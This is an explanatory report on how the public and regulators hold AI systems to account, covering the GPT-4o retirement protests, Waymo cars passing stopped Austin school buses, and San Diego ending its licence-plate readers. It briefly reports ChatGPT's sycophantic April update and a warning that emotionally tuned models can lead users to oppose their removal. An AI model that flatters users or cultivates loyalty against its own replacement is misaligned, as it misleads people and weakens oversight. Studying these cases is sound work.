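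Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats it as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the newer models were less capable, and rejects the claim that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which would make their loyalty a safety concern in itself. Wu's findings suggest that attachment was only one of several motives. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a relationship, 29% cited users' rights and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement.

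People who rely on a model for companionship or work need time to prepare for its removal. OpenAI could have addressed the complaint about lack of notice without deciding whether these users' attachment was healthy. Deciding how warm the next model should be is much harder because it requires evidence about how people fare over months of use, which thumbs-up ratings and protest posts cannot provide.

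### GPT-4o's retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that the August feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more ways to adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say whether this share included people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. Among 700 million users, 0.1% would be 700,000 people.

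Posts under #keep4o peaked around the retirement, above their August high, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The first protest had won subscribers about six more months. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business and education customers until 3 April to stop using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users responded by building their own imitations.

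The campaign was still running in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that people could keep using it without the company running it. Outside developers could still build products on GPT-4o, though Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

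OpenAI has given longer notice of some later retirements.

| Model removed from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3, August 2026 | 90 days |

Users may still dislike the replacement, however much notice they get. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the date in November 2026 and that the model's fans complained that GPT-6.2 was worse.

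### Consultation without obligation

After the April episode, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. That August it published *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports the results of a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

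Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also acknowledged that participants had judged answers without weighing competing concerns such as emotional reliance, the hardest question the GPT-4o protests raised.

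This kind of consultation can reach people who would never join a campaign, but OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions. Changing the Spec also does not guarantee that the model will change, since the Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the April update.

OpenAI updated the Spec in September 2025, partly in response to the consultation. The Spec's release notes list three more updates up to August 2026 and do not attribute any of them to public input. In one of these, in October 2025, OpenAI instructed models to avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance, which may have made ChatGPT less like the companion some protesters wanted back. In an undated explanation of its approach to the Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in methods such as collective alignment.

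None of these commitments creates a binding duty to follow up. OpenAI decides whether a fault is serious enough to block a release, how much notice is "plenty" and which public proposals to adopt. Its posts describe no outside body like Meta's Oversight Board that ChatGPT users could appeal to. California has a legal route for reporting critical AI safety incidents, but a change in a chatbot's tone would not normally qualify.

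### Faults that public protest misses

The April fault was unusually easy to protest about. Huge numbers of people saw it at once, they could demonstrate it with a screenshot, and some of the answers were funny. OpenAI also had a working earlier version ready to restore. Pi and colleagues found much the same conditions in the disputes that ended quickly.

Rare faults are far harder to spot. If a fault affected one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, it would reach 7,000 people a week, more than the number of accounts in Wu's study. But each person would see one strange answer and have no reason to think anyone else had seen it. A structured collection of reports could connect such cases, but a hashtag only helps people who already know they share a problem.

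Dull faults can last longer because few people want to share examples of them. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent on requests made with its "Extended" thinking setting. It restored the setting on 4 February, 25 days later. OpenAI doesn't say how it found the mistake, and some users may well have complained. Still, slightly hastier answers are less newsworthy than a burst of absurd praise, even if they cause more errors in people's work.

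Other people have no audience for their concerns or do not know whom to contact. Someone using a shop's chatbot may not know that it runs on an OpenAI model. If ChatGPT encourages a user's anger at a relative, the relative may suffer the consequences without ever seeing the conversation. In August 2025, free users had less influence than subscribers, who could cancel and who got their model back.

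Faults that people enjoy are the hardest to catch through user protest. Users objected to the April update because it flattered them too much. A model that flattered them a little less might have kept its good ratings and drawn no protest, while still encouraging some of them to make bad decisions.

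## Waymo and Austin's school buses: checking whether a fix worked

Unlike ChatGPT's users, the school district in Austin, Texas, could check for itself whether a company's fix had worked. In November 2025 Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told the district that it had updated its cars so they would no longer drive past stopped school buses. Cameras on the district's buses kept recording Waymo cars driving past while the buses were stopped.

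Waymo developed the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service, so it could update the whole fleet without waiting for anyone else.

### How the fault arose

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road. In 2024 the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The registered owner of a car caught on camera gets a violation notice by mail. Waymo is the registered owner of its driverless taxis, so the notices also served as complaints to the company. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* describes 19 videos of Waymo cars, recorded between 19 August and 14 November 2025.

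Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal government. Its cars are designed to avoid blocking certain vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive it on to clear the road.

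The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it, which Waymo later identified as the first known case. Waymo's own monitoring had detected it, and nobody issued a ticket. In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November the company sent every car an update that gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way.

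This explanation may not cover every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last of them on 14 November. By then, the district had 19 violations on video. Waymo may not have received citations for all of the other seven, or some may have had a different cause. Education Week (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. Any from before the August release must have had another cause, which the November update might not have fixed.

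### The district asks for a halt

Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that it had updated its software to resolve the problem. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

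Those five violations don't prove that the update failed, because some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo began sending out the update on 5 November and took 12 days to reach the whole fleet, and the last of the 19 videos dates from 14 November. But Waymo had told the district that the updates were in place when many of its cars did not yet have them.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had made more thorough updates and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. "They did not agree with our risk assessment", the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

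A halt would have been expensive because it would have covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo and the district also disagreed about what counted as a fix. Hoodline's *austin parents rip waymo as robotaxis blow past school buses* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its updates had "meaningfully improved performance", while the district wanted a guarantee. For example, a fleet that went from passing one stopped bus in 100 to passing one in 1,000 would have improved a great deal, but it would still be breaking the law.

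A bus camera recorded another violation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the update, which was stronger evidence that the update had not worked. Sneed concluded that the changes "did not resolve the issue or our concerns", according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

Early that month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. Waymo brought two cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

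A short test can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in 100. In a test with 50 stops, there is about a 60% chance that it makes no mistakes. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 stops in a row without a violation. Those stops would also have to be in real traffic, where other drivers are passing the bus and the car may need a person's help.

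### What the federal regulator can do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, was already investigating Waymo when the district sent its letter. A news report from Atlanta had prompted the investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car there had driven around the front of a bus, close to students who were getting off. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought other such incidents had likely occurred.

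| Step | Purpose | In Waymo's case |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA gathers evidence about a possible safety defect and how widespread it is | Opened 17 October 2025 |
| Recall | The company reports a defect and provides a remedy | Filed 10 December 2025, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Recall query | NHTSA examines whether the remedy was adequate | Opened 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles |

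The district's letter became part of the investigation four days after the district sent it, when the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped running cars at the times the district had requested, whether it had fixed the fault and whether it would file a recall.

On 3 December the agency followed up with 12 detailed requests for information, which Waymo had to answer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) warns of fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The district had no comparable penalties. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the tickets in Austin at $300 each, so even 24 would total only $7,200.

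Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the day before the agency sent its requests. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles and had finished updating them three weeks before it filed the recall, so the recall did not change the cars. But it put Waymo's account of the defect on the public record, along with the date by which the company said every car had the remedy. Anyone with a dated video of a violation could then check whether it happened before or after the fix.

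### A remote worker's wrong answer

The clearest account of a later violation comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements. It opened its investigation on 23 January 2026 and released preliminary findings in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

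At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

The Waymo car sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind followed, and there was no crash.

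Waymo designed its update for a different situation, in which a car determines without human help that it is blocking a bus. On East Oltorf Street, the car stopped, waited and sent a remote worker the right question, then acted on the wrong answer. Waymo's service includes these workers, the images they see, their training and the rules for when their answers override the car's software, so an update that makes a car wait for a bus may not help if a worker can mistakenly tell it to go.

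The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker answered "No". If the images were poor, Waymo might need to improve the video link. If one worker's mistake is enough to send a car past a bus, Waymo could require a second opinion or keep the car stopped while its own sensors detect an extended stop arm. Each change would need its own test. Repeating the parking-lot test would be of little use unless remote workers took part under realistic conditions.

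In its December letter, NHTSA had asked what role remote workers played around school buses and how they decided whether a car could go. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised wider concerns about driverless car companies' use of remote workers.

By mid-January, Austin ISD had counted 24 violations according to School Transportation News, or 23 according to Education Week. The district again asked Waymo to stop running cars in the mornings and afternoons on school days.

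### The regulator examines the remedy

NHTSA opened the recall query on 6 November 2026, citing "a large number of reported incidents". The agency found that most of the incidents identified during its preliminary evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said it had finished installing its update. It will assess whether that remedy was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895, about three-quarters of those Waymo owns.

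A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed. Two weeks earlier, NHTSA had opened another query after five owners of Ford Maverick trucks complained that their rear-view cameras still froze after a repair. Those owners knew that a dealer had worked on their trucks and could see the screen freeze again, whereas a child getting off a bus cannot tell which software a passing Waymo car is running. It was still possible to check Waymo's remedy by comparing the dates of videos with the date the company publicly gave for completing it.

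NHTSA's finding means that violations continued after the update, but it does not show how much the update helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and the period after the update was much longer. If, for example, there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the ten months after it, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three. More cars on the road or closer attention from schools could also have raised the later count.

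Outsiders can't work out the rates, because NHTSA's notice treats the total number of incidents as confidential. Austin's published figures are also incomplete. The district recorded 19 violations up to 14 November and about five more by mid-January. If NHTSA counted all 19, at least 20 incidents must have followed the remedy for them to be a majority. At least 15 of those would have to come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records. But Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's public table lists only eight citations from Austin, so the agency's count may differ from the district's.

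### Waymo's record and human drivers

Waymo said in its recall report that the fault had caused no collisions, and that a car driving past a bus could still detect and avoid people. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* cites the company's figure that its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and adds that independent analyses support its claim to be safer. If Waymo had suspended its service, some passengers would presumably have travelled with human drivers, who may have been more dangerous overall.

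That record covers all kinds of driving, and a car can be safer on average while handling one situation badly. Avoiding collisions in the past is also only partial evidence of safety, because the law is meant to protect a child who steps out unexpectedly.

Waymo claims more specifically, in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers set a low standard. On East Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that the district's cameras now catch a little over 7,000 violations a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000. At the rate of 1.5 a week given in the district's letter, Waymo's cars would commit 54 violations in a 36-week school year, less than 1% of the total.

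But there are far fewer Waymo cars than human drivers, so a fair comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped school bus. The table combines the 7,000 and 54 violations above with invented numbers of encounters.

| | Encounters with stopped buses | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 1,000,000 | 7,000 | 0.7% |
| Waymo, if its cars meet few buses | 5,000 | 54 | 1.1% |
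| Waymo, if its cars meet many buses | 20,000 | 54 | 0.3% |

Waymo's 54 violations could make it worse than the average driver or much better, depending on how often its cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked the company for that figure for each car, but neither the recall report nor the notice of the query includes it.

The figures would also have to cover the same streets and hours, since a car on a quiet road at noon meets few buses. Testing the update would require splitting Waymo's encounters by software version and by whether a remote worker was involved. The district's cameras would help because they record human-driven and driverless cars in the same way.

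Even a favourable result would not show that Waymo had fixed the fault. Hafezizadeh credits the fall in violations partly to fewer repeat offenders, which suggests some drivers change their behaviour after a ticket. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a mistake by one can recur across the fleet until the company changes the software or the way its staff work.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, which is the company's best recent evidence that it has fixed the problem. This is consistent with NHTSA's finding if the later incidents all happened between November and March, and Waymo may have made further changes that worked. A clean record in Austin would be encouraging because every district bus has cameras.

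A lack of citations elsewhere is weaker evidence that the fix worked. Koopman, a driverless car safety researcher, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases are probably "the tip of an iceberg", since many places have no cameras on their buses. Waymo's first known case brought no citation, and the months since March include the summer holidays. A count of encounters and violations since March, including those that only Waymo's monitoring detected, would be much more convincing.

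### What the district could not do

Austin ISD had dated videos from a camera system it controlled and could show that separate incidents formed a pattern. Waymo's engineers had identified the cause in October and finished installing the update three days before the district's letter of 20 November, so the company did not need the letter to find the fault. The videos mattered more after Waymo announced a fix, because they gave federal officials evidence that the company's assurances might be wrong. The NTSB has since made the district a formal party to its investigation, alongside Waymo.

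None of this gave the district power to pause the service, even for the few hours a day when its buses were running. The district had no equivalent of San Diego's yearly vote on whether to keep the city's licence-plate readers. In January it was still exploring its legal options. NHTSA had asked whether Waymo would stop running cars at those times, but did not order it to.

In a later recall report about a different fault, Waymo (2026) says it kept its cars off freeways until it could identify and address the causes. It began updating the cars on 16 June and started returning them to freeways nine days later. In Austin, however, Waymo judged that its cars could keep running during school hours while it worked on the school bus fault, and the district could not overrule it.

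## San Diego's licence-plate readers: a yearly vote on whether to continue

Unlike Austin's school district, San Diego's city council had the power to end the use of a surveillance system. Under a local law, the council votes every year on whether the police may keep using each of their surveillance tools. In December 2025 the council voted to keep a network of about 500 cameras that read licence plates, and 11 months later it voted to end the network.

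San Diego reviews its licence-plate readers every year and can vote to stop using them. New York's yearly bias audits of hiring tools, by contrast, end with a published figure, and nobody has to make a decision based on it.

### What the cameras do

The San Diego Police Department operates the cameras, which are mounted on streetlights. Ubicquia supplies them, and its subcontractor, Flock Safety, supplies the software that reads the plates.

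AI software reads the licence plate in each image and stores the number with the time and place. Police can then receive an alert when a wanted car passes, or look up where a particular car has been. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* reports that, according to the police, the system does not identify drivers or passengers. The department deletes the data after 30 days unless it is part of an investigation, a shorter period than many police forces in the county allow.

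Most objections in San Diego were about what the police or other agencies could learn when the software worked as intended, rather than about misread plates, so a more accurate model would not have resolved them. Anyone who knows where a car is parked at night and during the working day can often guess whose it is.

The city had already had a similar dispute. About a decade ago it agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors and cameras, which its sustainability department had proposed for tracking traffic and parking. Police realised more than a year later that the lights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes. Protests followed, and the system was shut down in 2020. This account comes from *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA),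 which works with immigrants and refugees. PANA belongs to the TRUST SD Coalition, which campaigned against both camera systems.

### How the TRUST Ordinance works

The first dispute led the council to pass the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022. The city also set up a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board to examine surveillance tools and advise the council. The table follows the procedure in the board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026).

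| Stage | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The department holds public meetings in the districts where it will use the tool, and writes a use policy and an impact report |
| Board review | The board has 90 days to support the tool, ask for changes or object |
| First council vote | The council decides whether the benefits outweigh the costs, whether civil rights are safe, and whether an effective alternative would be cheaper and less intrusive |
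| Yearly report | By 1 February, the department reports how it used the tool, who received the data, what audits found and what residents complained about |
| Yearly decision | The board gives its advice, and the council votes on whether use may continue |

Each year the board must consider three questions about every approved tool:

- Do the benefits to the community outweigh the costs?
- Is the city safeguarding civil rights and civil liberties?
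- Should use of the tool continue, stop or change to deal with the concerns people have raised?

The board only advises. If it gives no advice within 90 days, the department can go to the council without it, so a delay by the board does not hold up the tool. The council's vote is legally binding, but the mayor can veto a decision to end a tool.

### The board's advice to stop

In their 2024 report for the readers' first yearly review, the police stated that there had been no unauthorised access to the data. But outside agencies had searched it nearly 13,000 times between 29 December 2023 and 17 January 2024, according to Tamrat in the San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. The police blamed a Flock error at launch. In June 2025 they told the board and the council that they had left the episode out by mistake, and they added it to the San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025).

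Accounts differ on who made the searches. The mayor, Todd Gloria, said the error had given access to agencies within California. The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026), a summary compiled from other sources, states that the agencies searching included Border Patrol and ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Separately, the police had knowingly shared data with several federal agencies for criminal investigations that the police said were unrelated to immigration. They stopped after guidance from the state's justice department, and issued a formal order banning the practice in May 2025.

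On 5 November 2025 the board voted unanimously to advise the council to stop using the readers until the police had done four things. Its memo, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), asked for:

- a written statement from Flock that it had followed the city's policy, that nobody outside had received or accessed the data beyond what the police had reported, and that there had been no breaches
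- regular checks on Flock by someone qualified to make them
- a full summary of residents' complaints and concerns, with a response
- written rules dividing responsibility between the police and the city's IT department.

The board wanted Flock's statement because the city had no practical way to check for itself. The data was stored on Amazon's servers, and the access logs probably covered only the police department's part of Flock's system. A signed statement would prove little, but the city could hold the company to it. The board also noted that nobody at the city appeared to be reading Flock's security audits, and that the one the board had seen did not cover privacy.

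The board found that the police report neither adequately summarised residents' complaints nor answered them directly. The ordinance requires the report to address complaints. This duty to reply is the lightest kind of binding follow-up, but the board considered it central to the law's purpose. The police could have explained why a concern did not apply under the use policy, or why they thought the benefits outweighed it. The board was not asking them to agree with their critics.

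In a draft of the memo, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to approve the readers on condition that the police made the changes. At the meeting, members replaced this with advice to "cease" until the changes were complete. The conditions were similar, but under the draft the police could have argued for keeping the cameras on while they made the changes.

### Why the council kept the readers in 2025

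A week later, the council's Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to set aside the board's advice. The full council considered the readers on 9 December 2025, along with 53 other police technologies. KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025) describes nearly six hours of comment and debate, in which hundreds of residents spoke and most opposed the readers. The council approved 52 of the technologies unanimously, the streetlight cameras by 6–2 and the plate readers by 5–3. One of the nine members did not vote on the readers.

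Tamrat reports that the council added only two conditions, both proposed by city staff. Contractors would have to tell the city within 24 hours of receiving a federal or out-of-state warrant for the data, and the police would audit searches weekly instead of quarterly. The police had agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, but the council did not make continued use depend on the board's four conditions.

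The police argued that the readers helped a short-staffed department solve crimes. They credited the system with assisting more than 600 investigations since 2024, leading to more than 420 arrests and the recovery of at least 20 firearms and 440 stolen vehicles. Vehicle theft fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024.

The board had asked the police to put such numbers in context. For example, it noted that the readers had helped in 11 homicide investigations and asked how many homicides there were in a year.

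Even with that total, "assisted" could mean that the readers identified a killer or that they confirmed something detectives already knew. The board therefore also asked for past data, even if imperfect, on how many cases the police opened and closed. The fall in vehicle theft is also hard to interpret, because theft may have been falling for other reasons and the figure isn't compared with those from similar cities without readers.

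Tamrat puts total spending and commitments up to the end of 2025 at just under $5 million, or roughly $8,000 for each of the 600 investigations. The total also covers installation and the ordinary video cameras on the same poles, so it overstates the cost of the readers alone. Whether $8,000 is good value depends on how many of those cases the police would have solved without the readers.

Councilmember Marni von Wilpert listed crimes that the readers had helped to solve. She refused to give up the readers over what she called a "theoretical possibility" that the federal government could get the data (Figueroa, 2025, *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network*). Another supporter, Raul Campillo, argued that the city's policy protected people's data better than most people did themselves. Opponents answered that officials did not control the federal government and so could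 not promise safety from it. Henry Foster objected that the police captain who had handled the contract had retired and now worked for Flock.

In a memo the next day, *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, council leaders LaCava and Lee (2025) asked the police to look at other suppliers. They cited the change in federal policy, residents' concerns about Flock and the board's recommendations.

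### How the majority changed

| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Should the city install the readers? | Yes, 6–3 |
| December 2025 | Should they continue, at the first yearly review? | Yes, 5–3 |
| June 2026 | Should the budget cancel the contract, worth $2 million a year? | Four in favour, one short of the five needed |
| October 2026 | Should the council end their use? (committee vote) | Yes |
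| November 2026 | Should they continue, at the second yearly review? | No, 7–0 |

The first important change came on 13 October 2026, when Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the readers, called for their removal. He said many people feared the cameras were helping the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, and that families were afraid of being separated. McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* that his decision gave opponents a majority. The fear itself was a harm, since it could keep people from driving to work or taking their children to school, so his decision did not require proof that immigration officers were using San Diego's data.

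Residents had kept up the pressure since the 2025 vote. The TRUST SD Coalition, a group of more than 60 organisations, including labour unions, met nine days after that defeat to plan what to do next. In September 2026 the local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, sued the city and its police over the cameras. Campaigns elsewhere also helped, because San Diegans could point to other cities that were dropping Flock.

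On 12 November, the news site Voice of San Diego published *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026). The article reported that in August 2025 the department's internal affairs investigators had used the readers to look into an officer suspected of a sexual relationship with a woman he had met on a domestic violence call. They had the data searched for his personal car and hers.

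The police said their policy allowed this, and that internal affairs had used the readers in six investigations, each into a specific allegation of misconduct. The department had good reason to investigate whether an officer had exploited a victim of violence, but the woman herself was not accused of misconduct. According to The Dispute Index, the search did not show the two cars near each other, and location data from the officer's patrol car later placed it at her home. The police officers' union also objected to using the readers in non-criminal investigations.

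Campillo and von Wilpert withdrew their support. Campillo said that a tool meant to protect the community could not become "a means of inappropriate surveillance", and called for an immediate suspension and an audit. Opponents now had at least six of the nine votes, enough to override a veto. The mayor had said in October that limiting the readers would make life easier for criminals, but on 13 November he announced that he would not use his veto.

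The yearly review was due in December, but Council President Joe LaCava moved it to 16 November. That evening the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw permission for the readers. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the council also withdrew permission for the streetlight cameras, by 5–2, and let the police keep dozens of other surveillance tools.

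### Switching the system off

By noon the next day, every police officer had lost access to the system except two administrators who were closing it down. The police kept the data they had already saved as evidence, and the city began working with Flock to delete the rest. On 20 November Flock confirmed that it had "deactivated and disconnected" its services in San Diego.

The cameras were still on their poles, as *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (KPBS, 2026) reports. Ubicquia agreed to remove them at no cost to the city, and *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Ludy, 2026) gives the deadline as 1 February 2027.

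Anyone can see whether a camera has gone, and the city can test whether an officer's login still works. Deletion is harder to confirm, because the assurance comes from Flock and the board had warned a year earlier that the city could not independently check who had access to the data. The 30-day limit should help, because if it worked as intended, nearly everything the readers had recorded would have expired by mid-December without any special deletion. An outside examiner with access to Flock's storage could check for copies, and it would be worth doing this before the contractors become less willing to help a former customer.

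### How much the yearly review contributed

In December 2025 the council kept the readers even though members already knew about the outside searches, the board's objections and the unanswered complaints. The facts that changed votes in 2026 came from outside the review. Whitburn cited federal immigration enforcement, and Campillo cited a journalist's discovery about searches made 15 months earlier.

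The council might also have ended the system without the ordinance. In June, it came within one vote of doing so through the budget. KPBS counted 20 places across the country that had voted in 2025 to disable, reject or end their use of Flock, and probably not all of them had a law like San Diego's.

Still, the review made it easier to act. The final vote came four days after the report about internal affairs, because the council already had the question on its calendar and only had to move it forward. Members did not need to find a breach of contract or wait for the next budget. During the first dispute, when the city had no such law, the cameras were shut off about two years after police started using the streetlight footage.

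A scheduled vote also means that supporters need a majority to keep a tool, rather than opponents needing one to cancel it. In December 2025, supporters had to find the votes to continue, and got five. In June 2026, opponents needed five votes to cancel the contract, and got four. An evenly split council could therefore stop a tool at a yearly review but leave it running in a budget debate. The mayor's veto weakens this advantage for opponents, so it mattered that they reached six votes.

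Because the vote was held every year, campaigners who lost could try again. After the 2025 vote, Homayra Yusufi of PANA told Tamrat that the next yearly report would give them "another bite at the apple". A residents' group can keep volunteers together more easily when the next vote is 12 months away than when there may not be another.

The board's work also led to smaller changes, separate from the final vote, in the rules for tools that the council kept. After the board asked for stricter auditing in April 2025, the police ordered quarterly audits of every surveillance tool. In July they began requiring officers to enter a case number or another specific reference for each search, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025).

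But such audits check only whether a search followed the department's policy as the department understands it. Because the police considered the internal affairs searches legitimate, even a weekly audit might well have passed them. To catch that kind of problem, someone outside the department would have to see what the searches were for and ask whether the policy should allow them.

The review therefore probably affected how quickly and cleanly the system ended more than whether it ended. Politics decided most of the votes. That isn't a defect in the process, since elected members are supposed to respond to residents, but it means another city could adopt the same ordinance and keep its cameras.

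### The work of reviewing everything

The ordinance gave departments one year to put all their existing surveillance technology through review. StateScoop reported that in July 2023 the mayor's office counted more than 300 technologies that would need review, and the council extended the deadline by three years, to September 2026. The board asks in its guide that city staff submit at least one existing tool a month, but if the whole city submitted only one a month, 300 tools would take 25 years.

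In January 2024 the council also voted 6–2 to narrow the law. Supporters argued that the law covered uncontroversial systems, such as city employees' key cards for entering buildings. Their argument had some merit, because 52 of the 54 police tools at the December 2025 meeting passed with no votes against, and each had still needed a policy, a report and a place on the agenda.

Most of the people doing this work are not specialists. The board told the council that San Diego had no paid professional privacy staff, so departments were leaving compliance to employees who might lack the training. Portland's core team consists of two privacy professionals, two equity professionals and a lawyer, according to a presentation to the board (City of San Diego, 2025). A similar team in San Diego could have read Flock's audits and pressed the police for better crime figures, leaving the volunteers to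 judge whether the benefits justified using the readers.

A board's independence matters as well as its expertise. In Palm Springs, California, the police created the board that reviews them. City legislation created San Diego's board, so the police could not abolish it for advising the council to switch off their cameras.

Sorting tools by risk would save more time than extending deadlines. The guide already calls for the board to rank existing technology by potential impact, and the council could approve low-risk tools as a group unless a resident or board member objected. Exempting whole categories from review is riskier. The 2024 amendment removed databases and security cameras from public review, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026), but the city's first streetlight cameras would have seemed just as harmless when the sustainability department proposed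 them for counting traffic.

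## Legal rights to complain in the European Union and California

San Diego's council ended the city's use of license plate readers in a vote that a local law required. Most people affected by an AI system have no similar vote to influence, but some can complain to a public authority under a general law. How much a complaint helps depends on what the authority must do in response.

In the European Union, an authority's duties when it receives a complaint differ greatly between two laws. Under the AI Act of 2024, it must take the complaint into account. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, it must handle the complaint, report back to the person who made it, and defend its decision in court if challenged. In California, members of the public can report a catastrophic AI incident to the state, but the state does not have to review the report.

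### Complaints under the AI Act

The AI Act treats AI largely as a product. It bans a few uses, requires companies to disclose others, and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". Each member state appoints *market surveillance authorities* to enforce the Act. Authorities of this type also check whether toys and machines on sale are safe.

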